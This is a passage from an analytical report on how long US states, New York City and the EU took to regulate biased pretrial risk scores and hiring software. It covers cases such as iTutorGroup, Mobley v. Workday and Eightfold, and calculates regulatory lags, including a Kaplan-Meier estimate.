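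Openness did not slow the spread of the tools. Chaney thought that 33 of Idaho's 44 counties already used one in 2019, and Bannock County adopted the Public Safety Assessment, starting in 2023. The Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re* (2024) then barred judges, from January 1, 2025, from considering any tool the court hasn't approved. The court approved two, the Public Safety Assessment and one from Virginia, on the condition that somebody validates them on local data within five years and every five years after that. Validation means checking the scores against what defendants did. The order doesn't mention bias, so a tool could meet its terms while making more mistakes about one group than another.

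### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 36 in 2019, while SB 10 was still suspended. Harris and Lofstrom describe it as a response to the criticism that scores would deepen racial inequality, and it applies whether or not the state requires scores. Each pretrial services agency that uses a tool had to validate it by July 1, 2021, and must revalidate it at least every three years, according to California Courts' *Pretrial Release*. The tests must check for "bias or disparate effect based on gender, income level, race, or ethnicity", and the agencies must publish the results.

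Like New York City's bias audit rule for hiring tools, SB 36 does not require an agency to drop a tool that performs badly. It also has no known fine for missing the deadline. The state's Judicial Council keeps a list of agencies that have complied and publishes a yearly report on pretrial outcomes and possible bias. Californians can generally ask a court to order a public agency to do its legal duty, so SB 36 is probably enforceable, but no one is known to have tried.

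New York changed its bail law in April 2019, effective January 1, 2020. The law ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and many nonviolent felonies and left risk scores optional. Any tool that courts use must be validated, publicly available and free of racial or gender bias, according to *Pretrial Release*, a National Conference of State Legislatures presentation (Widgery, 2020). New York enacted the kind of condition that Idaho had just dropped, but made it easier to pass by not defining bias statistically, which avoided Idaho's difficulty. The rule will be harder to apply as a result, because a court would have to choose between competing measures of fairness.

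New York also restricted what a score may predict. Courts there may not base release on a forecast of future danger, so a tool can estimate only whether someone will return to court. That excludes rearrest, the outcome most exposed to bias in policing. Blount points out that missed court dates are an imperfect measure too, since most people who miss one are not trying to escape. The legislature allowed bail for more charges in 2020, which Blount overstates as rescinding the reform. That November, *The Statutory Framework of Pretrial Release* (Widgery, 2020) still listed the state's restrictions on bail for most misdemeanors.

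Illinois abolished cash bail without making risk scores mandatory, a requirement that had divided reformers. California's voters had rejected SB 10, which combined the two changes. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act on February 22, 2021. It was due to apply from January 1, 2023, but a lawsuit by local prosecutors and sheriffs delayed it until September 18 of that year, after the state's Supreme Court had upheld it. Judges may consult a regularly validated score when they set conditions of release, but it cannot be the sole basis for keeping someone in jail. If a judge uses a score, the defense must receive the scoring system and may challenge the tool's validity.

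### How many states limit the scores

The main state laws, sorted by direction, look like this. New Jersey has two rows because its duties point in opposite directions.

| Law | Direction | Enactment | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey: judges must consider a score | Requires | August 11, 2014 | January 1, 2017 |
| New Jersey: no discriminatory recommendations | Limits | August 11, 2014 | January 1, 2017 |
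| California SB 10 | Requires | August 2018 | Never |
| Idaho HB 118 | Exposes | Spring 2019 | July 1, 2019 |
| New York bail law | Limits | April 2019 | January 1, 2020 |
| California SB 36 | Tests and exposes | October 2019 | July 1, 2021, for the first validation |
| Illinois Pretrial Fairness Act | Limits | February 22, 2021 | September 18, 2023 (earlier plan: January 1, 2023) |

At least five states therefore have a statute that limits the scores, requires testing of them or requires transparency about them. Only four of these statutes, in Idaho, New York, California and Illinois, can be used to measure how long lawmakers took to respond to ProPublica's report, because New Jersey's ban on discriminatory recommendations predates the report by 21 months.

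Laws that spread the tools were more common than laws that limited them. In November 2020, Widgery counted seven states that required courts to adopt or consider scores in at least some cases: Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii, Indiana, Kentucky, New Jersey and Vermont. Eight more authorized or encouraged them, including New York and Illinois. Her presentation in May had listed ten states in a broader group that "authorize, encourage or regulate" the tools. The extra two are probably Idaho and California. She describes their laws in the presentation, but they are not on the November list.

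Other counts differ, partly because courts can impose scores without a statute. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Many states require or recommend the use of a pretrial RAT* counts 13 states where a law or court order required the scores and 12 where a statute allowed or recommended them. The two sources also conflict on Iowa. Widgery calls it the only state to prohibit the scores, while Mapping Pretrial Injustice reports that the governor ended a four-county pilot in December 2018 and that no legislation was in place. A ban would be the strongest limit in the country, but Iowa is better left out of the total until someone confirms the ban in the text of a statute.

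These national counts all date from around 2020, so the figure of five may miss newer laws. No known statute from 2025 or 2026 limits the scores. Idaho's approval and validation order began to apply in January 2025, but it came from a court.

New Jersey's legislature has amended its reform three times without changing how the tool is tested. Since 2022, staff have had to recommend against release for people facing certain gun charges, whatever their scores, and a 2023 amendment did much the same for some car thefts. The latest amendment, in force since January 12, 2026, gives judges more than 48 hours in gun cases that need ballistics tests. Fear of crime has made lawmakers less willing to let the score determine the recommendation, and the people whose scores they overrode are now more likely to stay in jail.

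## Older discrimination and credit law applied to the new tools

Title VII and several other old laws can already apply to hiring software. On paper, an employer's lawyer would be largely right to object that there was never a gap in the law, and that New York City and Illinois spent years duplicating existing rules. But enforcement has been slow. The first known payment under the old laws for a biased hiring program came in September 2023, nearly five years after the Reuters story about Amazon. The most closely watched case, against the software company Workday, began in February 2023 and has not reached a trial.

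### What the old laws already required

Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects disabled people. These laws forbid discriminatory decisions however the employer reaches them, even though they don't mention software.

The 1978 selection guidelines come closer to a rule for résumé rankers, because they cover any procedure an employer uses to choose among candidates. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), employers must keep enough records to assess the procedure's impact and, where appropriate, documents showing that it is a valid test for the job. An employer that did this would already have much of the material for a New York City bias audit, though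 the guidelines don't require publication. They also don't cover age, which matters in the Workday case.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which addresses secret and inaccurate files, applies to companies that gather information about people and sell reports that employers, lenders or insurers use to make decisions about them. Before ordering such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute errors with the company that compiled it.

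Whether these duties protected anyone depends on whether a rejected applicant could find out what had happened, prove it, and win.

### iTutorGroup and the two birth dates

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 applicants in all. Legal Dive describes how one of them found out. She applied with her real birth date, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent in the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

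Few applicants get evidence that good. Her controlled experiment on the software worked because the rule was so crude. If a model had slightly marked down people with early graduation dates, she would have received an ordinary rejection and had nothing to compare it with.

The iTutorGroup rejections date from March and April 2020, according to Greenberg Traurig. The EEOC sued the company in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The two sides reported a settlement to the court on August 9, 2023, and the consent decree followed on September 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 in damages and back pay, an average of less than $1,830 per person. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it cannot ask for a birth date before making an offer.

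The rejected applicants therefore waited about three and a half years, including more than two before the EEOC went to court. That is quick for a discrimination case, but this one was easy. Greenberg Traurig called the settlement the agency's first over workplace AI, yet the software only applied two age limits that somebody had typed in. Such a rule is intentional discrimination, so the EEOC didn't need statistics. The case is little guide to how the old laws deal with a model that has learned a bias nobody chose.

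### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case is a much harder test of older discrimination law. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who, according to Fisher Phillips, identifies as having anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success. On February 21, 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

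Suing the vendor made sense, since one company's software might explain rejections by a hundred employers. But the statutes regulate employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday says it is only a software supplier. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 and let Mobley rewrite it.

That July she allowed the case to go ahead on one of his two theories, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of its customers because they had handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, and the statutes treat an employer's agent as an employer. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing in the complaint showed that it recruited candidates.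 The EEOC had filed a brief supporting the agent theory. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge also wanted to avoid a loophole that would let employers hand their decisions to a company the law doesn't reach. The EU's top court reasoned in a similar way about SCHUFA's credit scores.

The ruling goes further than New York City's law, which puts no duties on vendors. But it established only that Workday would be liable if Mobley's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it.

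On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which other people with the same complaint could join only by signing up. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as a "low bar". Mobley had to allege a common policy, and the judge accepted that Workday's use of AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed it was the country's first certification of an age-bias collective over AI in hiring. People had until March 7, 2026, to join, and more than 15,000 did.

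In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday challenged the age claim by arguing that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. The word "employees" in Illinois's 2024 amendment raises a similar doubt. A court in Judge Lin's district had ruled in 2017 that applicants can sue too, but Workday argued that a later Supreme Court decision had undermined that ruling. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked to file a brief opposing Workday. The age claim was still in the case in November, but a higher court could adopt Workday's reading, which would end most age claims over hiring software that nobody designed to discriminate.

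Other rulings in 2026 moved the case forward only slightly. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up a March 6 order as "not much, carry on". In June the judge let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

### Whether the software scored anyone

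The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike a collective, a class normally includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years, and describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

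Three Workday features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to set them up. If so, a court may have to judge thousands of separate policies rather than one.

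Workday's argument about the people who joined the collective is more damaging. To belong, a person must show that one of these features scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. By its count, the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations include 112 that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, those features could not have affected applicants at about four in five of those employers.

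Workday adds that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This argument is much weaker because people joined the case after employers had turned them down, so their outcomes would look alike even if the software had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for everyone who applied, including those who were hired.

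Nobody in the Workday case seems able to make that comparison for age, the subject of the central claim. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the company and its customers handed over do not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Researchers could measure adverse impact in the pymetrics data because many applicants had reported their race.

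These are one side's arguments, and Judge Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, a little over four years after Mobley sued. If she breaks up the collective, the 15,000 people in it would have to sue separately or drop their claims.

### Eightfold and the credit reporting route

A newer lawsuit avoids the problem of proving bias because it does not claim discrimination. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in a California state court. Their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, relies on the FCRA, a similar California law on investigative reports, and the state's law against unfair competition.

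The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells rankings to large employers. Its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Each applicant allegedly gets a score from 0 to 5 for their likelihood of success, and some get labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads the application. The plaintiffs say this makes Eightfold's output a consumer report, like a background check. If so, Eightfold should have had its customers certify that they were following the law, and applicants should have had notice, a chance to refuse and a way to correct mistakes. Workforce Bulletin lists these among the duties Eightfold allegedly ignored.

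The Federal Trade Commission has treated online profiles as consumer reports before. In 2012 the data company Spokeo, which marketed profiles built partly from social networks to recruiters, paid $800,000 to settle the agency's charges under the FCRA. But Spokeo sold its profiles to anyone who wanted them. A vendor that mainly scores the résumés an employer sends it could argue that it is analyzing the employer's own data, as a spreadsheet does. The outcome of the case may therefore depend on whether Eightfold gathers outside data and how much its scores rely on that data.

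Under the FCRA, a person can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving that they would have got the job, and a secret report violates the law even if it is accurate and fair. But a successful lawsuit against Eightfold would not make its software less biased, because the company could comply by sending notices and letting people correct their files.

The lawsuit now has a federal case number, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, there is no known ruling on whether the scores are consumer reports.

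### The federal retreat

The EEOC sued iTutorGroup and supported Mobley's theory in court, but federal agencies have since withdrawn from much of this work. In January 2025, a week after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. That April Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to rely on disparate impact as little as the law allows. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, says the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. In May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2024 advice that the FCRA can apply to algorithmic scores of workers.

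Withdrawing guidance doesn't change what employers must do, but ending enforcement makes a violation much less risky. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in their civil rights cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Justice Department's opinion of June 9, 2026, against the selection guidelines therefore confirmed existing policy. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had requested the opinion, and The Employer Handbook notes that her agency had stopped bringing these cases before it was issued.

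The EEOC filed about 97 substantive lawsuits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Littler (2026), about as many as the year before, but it now gives priority to intentional discrimination. It could still bring the iTutorGroup case today, because an explicit age limit is intentional discrimination. It would be unlikely to pursue a case over a résumé ranker that had learned from ten years of hiring records to rank men higher.

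The agency also wants to stop collecting some of the data that would reveal such a pattern. On July 21, 2026, it voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. Employers have filed these reports since 1966, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). The reports cover only employees, so they could never show whom a program rejected. The applicant records required by the 1978 guidelines are more useful for that, but their future is unclear. On June 24, the White House's regulatory office extended approval for the record-keeping until June 30, 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). In early July, the EEOC's agenda listed a plan to abolish it. The agency has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according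 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final withdrawal is known as of December 5.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

Private plaintiffs can still rely on disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green. A rejected applicant can file a charge with the EEOC, get a notice of the right to sue, and take the claim to court. Applicants can also rely on the FCRA where a company has compiled a secret report, and on state laws, including California's civil rights rules and Illinois's 2024 amendment.

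It is harder for applicants to sue without the government. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, but an applicant usually has to get past a motion to dismiss first, with little more than a rejection email as evidence. Someone who proves disparate impact under Title VII, but not intent, can win back pay and a court order but no compensatory or punitive damages. Few lawyers could afford to bring that case for one person. Certification in the Workday case is therefore important, because a claim that is too expensive for one applicant may be practical if a million applicants sue together.

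### Immediate duties, slow judgments

| Case | Older law it relies on | Suit filed | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | ADEA (1967) | May 2022 | Consent decree on September 8, 2023 |
| Workday | Title VII (1964), ADEA (1967), Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | February 21, 2023 | Certification hearing set for March 9, 2027 |
| Eightfold | FCRA (1970) | January 20, 2026 | In federal court, with no known ruling on the scores |

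The old laws have one clear advantage over new ones because they applied to hiring software from its first use, so a court can compensate people for rejections that happened years before the judgment. A new statute usually protects only people who seek jobs after its requirements begin to apply. The classes proposed in the Workday case go back six years, well before any American law on biased hiring software applied.

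The delay comes afterwards, in proving what happened, and it also occurs in cases that don't involve software. Duke Power introduced its intelligence test requirement on July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, and the Supreme Court did not rule against it until March 1971. The workers in that case knew they had to pass a test, but an applicant today may not know that a program scored them, which makes it hard even to start a case.

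The iTutorGroup decree, the first penalty over hiring software under the ADEA, came 65 days after New York City began enforcing its bias audit law on July 5, 2023. No such penalty is known under Title VII. Spokeo's payment shows that by 2012 regulators could use the FCRA against online profiles of job candidates, but no penalty for a hiring score is known.

Many people in the Workday collective may lose their place in the case because they can't show that the software scored them. New disclosure rules, such as Colorado's duty to explain rejections, could help people use the older discrimination and credit laws.

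## Calculating the lag

The first rule aimed at biased hiring software became enforceable 4.7 years after Reuters reported on Amazon's recruiting models, and it applied only in New York City. Job applicants in California and Illinois waited about seven years for such a rule, and those in the European Union will wait at least 9.1 years. In most American states, the wait has no end date yet. An average of the finished waits would leave those states out, so the calculation has to treat them separately.

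### From dates to years

Each lag below is the number of days from October 10, 2018, the date of the Reuters story, to a later date, divided by 365.25. For New York City, the later date is July 5, 2023, so the lag is 1,729 days, or 4.73 years.

| Rule | Enactment | Lag to enactment | Start of duties | Lag to start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: notice of AI video interviews | August 9, 2019 | 0.8 years | January 1, 2020, with no penalty | 1.2 years |
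| New York City: bias audit | December 11, 2021 | 3.2 years | July 5, 2023, when enforcement began | 4.7 years |
| California: civil rights rules | June 27, 2025 | 6.7 years | October 1, 2025 | 7.0 years |
| Illinois: ban on discriminatory effects | August 9, 2024 | 5.8 years | January 1, 2026 | 7.2 years |
| Colorado: notice, explanation and review | May 14, 2026 | 7.6 years | January 1, 2027, as scheduled | At least 8.2 years |
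| California: privacy rules | September 23, 2025 | 7.0 years | January 1, 2027, as scheduled | At least 8.2 years |
| EU: high-risk duties for hiring tools | August 1, 2024 | 5.8 years | December 2, 2027, as scheduled | At least 9.1 years |

Illinois's 1.2-year lag is the shortest in the table and the least meaningful, because the 2019 law addressed secrecy rather than bias and has no penalty. Illinois took six years longer to deal with biased hiring software.

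The EU and Illinois enacted their main rules eight days apart, in August 2024, so their lags to enactment are nearly the same. The difference arose entirely after enactment. People in Illinois could rely on their rule from January 2026, and Europeans will have to wait 23 months longer.

The last three lags are minimums that depend on a schedule. As of December 5, 2026, the observed lag for the EU's duties was a little over eight years, and they had still not taken effect. The 9.1-year figure assumes that lawmakers will not amend the Act again to bring the start date forward.

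### Other starting dates

The starting date affects these results far more than any postponement does. The next table repeats the calculation for four of the rules. It uses mid-May for the 2026 study of the vendor pymetrics because only the month is known.

| Starting date | Illinois, video interviews | New York City | Illinois, ban | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5, 1988: editorial on St George's | 31.8 | 35.3 | 37.8 | 39.7 |
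| October 17, 2017: Ghosh's warning | 2.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| October 10, 2018: Reuters on Amazon | 1.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| May 2026: pymetrics study | −6.4 | −2.9 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

A forecaster could therefore calculate a lag for New York City anywhere from −2.9 to 35.3 years using only correct dates. However, changing the starting date moves every hiring lag by the same amount, so the order of the jurisdictions and the gaps between them stay the same. New York City's enforcement began 2.5 years before Illinois's ban applied, whichever starting date is used. So the record is better evidence of which jurisdictions were faster than of how long regulation takes.

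For pretrial risk scores, the two starting dates are ProPublica's COMPAS article of May 23, 2016, and Whiteacre's study, taken as July 1, 2006.

| Law limiting, testing or exposing the scores | Application | Lag from ProPublica | Lag from Whiteacre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | July 1, 2019 | 3.1 years | 13.0 years |
| New York | January 1, 2020 | 3.6 years | 13.5 years |
| California SB 36 | July 1, 2021 | 5.1 years | 15.0 years |
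| Illinois | September 18, 2023 | 7.3 years | 17.2 years |

The median of the four lags from ProPublica is 4.4 years, which looks shorter than the lag for hiring rules, possibly because legislatures fund and direct the courts that use the scores, while hiring rules have to bind thousands of private employers. But the figure also leaves out the states that never passed such a law.

### How many states have a hiring rule

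The count includes a state if it has a statute or regulation that specifically addresses automated tools in employment, forbids discrimination through them, already applies, and can be enforced by an agency or a private person. As of December 5, 2026, five states qualify: California, Connecticut, Illinois, New Jersey and Texas.

Three of the five are open to challenge. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) cover every kind of disparate impact, and hiring software is one example among many. According to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025), they explain how automated application tools and facial analysis can break the state's discrimination law. The division told businesses worried about costs that the rules only "codify existing legal rights and precedents". If that is a reason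 to leave New Jersey out, it seems to apply to California too, because the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes that state's rules as clarifying how existing law applies. California did add a duty to keep the software's data for four years, but it would still be hard to justify counting one state and not the other.

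Texas bans only intentional discrimination with AI, according to Brightmine's *AI laws by state and locality*, a chart for human resources managers. The ban would not cover a model like Amazon's, which learned to prefer men though no one intended it to. Applicants also can't sue under the law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Several State AI Laws Set to Go into Effect in 2026* (2025).

Connecticut's law is the newest. As of October 1, 2026, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying the software made the decision. LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* (2026) adds that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's testing for bias. The duty to notify applicants doesn't start until October 1, 2027.

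Several other states come close. Colorado's duties begin 27 days too late to count. Maryland's law requires consent to facial recognition in interviews but does not deal with bias. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. In New York, only New York City has a rule. California's newest law, SB 947, signed on September 30, 2026, doesn't affect the count. The state already qualifies, and the law covers discipline and dismissal, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

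LexisNexis also lists five states with laws on AI discrimination or notice at work, but it includes Colorado instead of New Jersey. If the count required both a ban on discriminatory effects and a new duty for employers, only California and Illinois would qualify.

### The median that has not arrived

The median lag among the five states that regulated hiring software is 7.2 years, but this underestimates how long states typically take. The figure suffers from selection on success, which means choosing cases because the event happened in them. The other 45 states have already gone longer than 7.2 years without a rule. New York City's lag has the same problem, since the city is in the table because it acted, and nobody tabulates the thousands of American cities that didn't.

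The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a standard way to include unfinished cases. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. At each date when something happens, it takes the number of cases still waiting just beforehand, calculates the share that remained waiting afterward, and multiplies that share by the running total:

share still waiting = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

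n is the number of states still without a rule just before a given date, and d is the number whose rule began to apply on that date. The lag starts on October 10, 2018 for all 50 states.

| Rule begins to apply | State | Lag in years | Waiting beforehand (n) | Share that kept waiting | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | California | 6.98 | 50 | 49/50 | 98% |
| December 15, 2025 | New Jersey | 7.18 | 49 | 48/49 | 96% |
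| January 1, 2026 | Illinois and Texas | 7.23 | 48 | 46/48 | 92% |
| October 1, 2026 | Connecticut | 7.98 | 46 | 45/46 | 90% |

The remaining 45 states are right-censored at 8.15 years, the time from the Reuters story to December 5, 2026. The median lag is the time it takes for the share of states without a rule to fall to 50 percent. That share is still 90 percent, and another 20 states would need a rule to bring it down to 50, so we can say only that the median exceeds 8.15 years. This would be true even if all five states with rules had acted within a year of the Reuters story, because the median depends on how many states have acted as well as how fast they did it.

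Colorado will bring the share of states without rules down to 88 percent in January. Under the stricter count, which includes only two states, it is 96 percent. The share is smaller when measured by population, because the five states with rules include California and Texas, the two largest. By the Census Bureau's 2024 estimates, those five states hold about 28 percent of the US population, and adding New York City brings the figure to about 31 percent.

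Here, simple division (45 / 50) gives the same answer as the Kaplan-Meier estimate, because every state was under observation until the same day. The method is more useful when observation ends at different times. Suppose a law tracker had stopped covering 20 of the states without rules in late December 2025. That would leave 28 states under observation just before January 1, and the estimate would be 0.96 × 26/28 × 25/26, or 86 percent. Dropping the 20 states entirely would give 25 / 30, or 83 percent, and assuming that they never passed anything would give 90 percent. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses what is known about the 20 states up to the day the tracker stopped, and assumes only that they resemble the rest afterward.

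It cannot estimate when, or whether, the median will arrive, because some states may never pass a rule. It also treats the states as independent trials, although legislators copy each other. The original Colorado bill, for example, closely matched one in Connecticut. Fifty states therefore provide less evidence than fifty independent trials would.

The same calculation gives a similar result for pretrial risk scores. New Jersey's limit predates the ProPublica investigation, and four of the other 49 states are known to have acted since. Up to 92 percent of the 49 therefore still had no such law after 10.5 years, though the share may be lower because the count may omit newer laws.

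### Postponements

Of six hiring rules whose original start date has passed, three started late or have yet to start.

| Rule | Days from enactment to planned start | Planned start | Actual or current start | Delay | Effect on the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 386 | January 1, 2023 | July 5, 2023 | 6 months | Same law, with detailed rules |
| Colorado | 625 | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 11 months | Much weaker on discrimination |
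| EU | 731 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months | Largely the same, but more older tools are exempt |
| Illinois, video interviews | 145 | January 1, 2020 | January 1, 2020 | None | Same |
| Illinois, ban | 510 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | None | Same |
| California, civil rights | 96 | October 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | None | Same |

The delayed rules all required companies to produce something new, such as an audit, a risk assessment or technical documentation, and officials or standards bodies still had to work out the details of each. The rules that took effect on time mostly banned an outcome or required a notice. Illinois's ban is the most useful comparison because it took effect on time even though the state hadn't finished its notice rules.

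A long gap before a law applies may also make postponement more likely, because it gives opponents time to organize. The three delayed laws had planned gaps of more than a year, but so did Illinois's ban, which wasn't delayed. Six cases are too few to tell whether the delays came from the length of the gap or the kind of duty the law imposed.

Colorado delayed its law twice, first by five months and then by six. Epstein Becker Green's *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026) notes that a state working group proposed the second date, January 1, 2027, in a draft bill that March. xAI did not sue until April, which is further reason to doubt that its lawsuit caused the second delay.

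The EU's date could slip again. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, tracks the progress of the standards whose lateness was a main reason for the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development with less than fourteen months to go.

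Postponements account for only 11 percent of the lag in New York City and Colorado, and 15 percent in the EU. Most of the lag came before the legislatures had agreed on anything.

### Earlier counts

Estimates of how long governments take to respond to new technology differ mainly because they use different dates. In *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, notes from June 2013, the writer Gwern defined the lag as the time from a technology becoming feasible to the rules that react to it. He estimated more than five years for high-frequency trading, in which computers trade shares within fractions of a second, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking.

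Each estimate depends on what counts as a response. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American regulators published rules for halting trades in individual stocks on June 10, 35 days later. Gwern thought those early changes did little, so he treated the case as open. For self-driving cars, he counted from a 2005 race in which several vehicles finished the course to a Nevada law of 2011. But Nevada passed that law at Google's urging to let companies test their cars, so it was closer to permission than to a restriction. The 30-year estimate for hacking is also hard to reproduce. The notes run from the discovery of a way to make free phone calls in the mid-1960s to federal statutes in the mid-1980s, about 20 years. Reaching 30 years seems to require a later end date, perhaps when prosecutions became routine.

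The Governance Lag Index, by the AI safety project Failure First, is closer to the method used here. For each of 90 AI failures or weaknesses between 2013 and early 2026, it records when the problem was first publicly documented, when the first nonbinding framework appeared, when a binding law was enacted, and when an enforcement body could act. Only nine of the 90 reached the last stage, with a median lag of 2,032 days, or 5.6 years. The project acknowledges the other 81 but excludes them from its headline median. Including them could not shorten the median, and might show that it has not yet been reached. Checking this would require the dates of all 90, since a weakness documented in 2025 has had little time to lead to a law.

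The shortest lag in the index was the 65 days between a Waymo car's near miss with a school bus and the recall. It was that short because the federal road safety agency already had authority over cars. In the hiring table, a case like this would go in a separate row for old law applied to a new tool.

COMPAS has the longest lag, at 3,008 days. The index classes it as predictive policing, even though Broward County used it mainly for pretrial release decisions. The index lists 2024 as the year a regulator could first act, but names no law. Counting 3,008 days from ProPublica's article gives August 17, 2024, but no known rule on risk scores started that day. The nearest candidate is the EU AI Act, which entered into force 16 days earlier, but its high-risk duties for law enforcement won't apply until December 2027 and would not protect a defendant in Florida. If any jurisdiction's law counts,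 Idaho's transparency law gives a much earlier end date, July 2019. If the law must protect people in Broward County, no end date is known and the case should be open.

Reopening the COMPAS case would lower the mean lag from 1,825 days for the nine finished cases to about 1,677 days for the remaining eight. The official record would look five months faster because one more harm turned out to have no remedy. Any average of finished cases has this flaw, since it leaves out harms that have not been remedied.

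A third approach is to count the days from a product's launch, as *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* did with ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT after 120 days, China's interim rules on generative AI applied after 258, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began after 976. Italy was fastest because it didn't need a new law, so its lag isn't directly comparable to the EU's.

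### Whether waiting makes better law

These figures show how long people waited for a rule, but a longer wait is worse only if an early rule would have been a good one. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislators are far more likely to err by rushing than by waiting. Dickinson and Frazier consider statutes "sticky" because businesses reorganize around them and compliance staff come to depend on them. Their example is a California flammability rule for furniture, which became a national standard in practice and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms emerged only later. They would rather let courts apply old doctrines such as negligence to new facts. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want laws that expire unless renewed, take effect only when the enforcing agency is ready, and require a review of whether they worked.

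Dickinson and Frazier warn that requiring audits without paying for the expertise to evaluate them produces only the appearance of oversight, and New York City's experience supports this. The city gave its enforcement agency no new resources, and the agency missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller later found. The idea of starting a law only when the groundwork is ready resembles the Commission's original plan for the EU delay.

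The evidence that rules are hard to change once adopted is weaker. Colorado rewrote its law before anyone had to comply with it, and the EU amended its AI Act within two years. New York City's definition of a covered tool has not changed, but its law has the fewest companies visibly complying, so no one has much reason to defend the definition. Courts are also slow, as Mobley's case against Workday shows. Dickinson and Frazier reply that being slow can be better than locking in a mistake.

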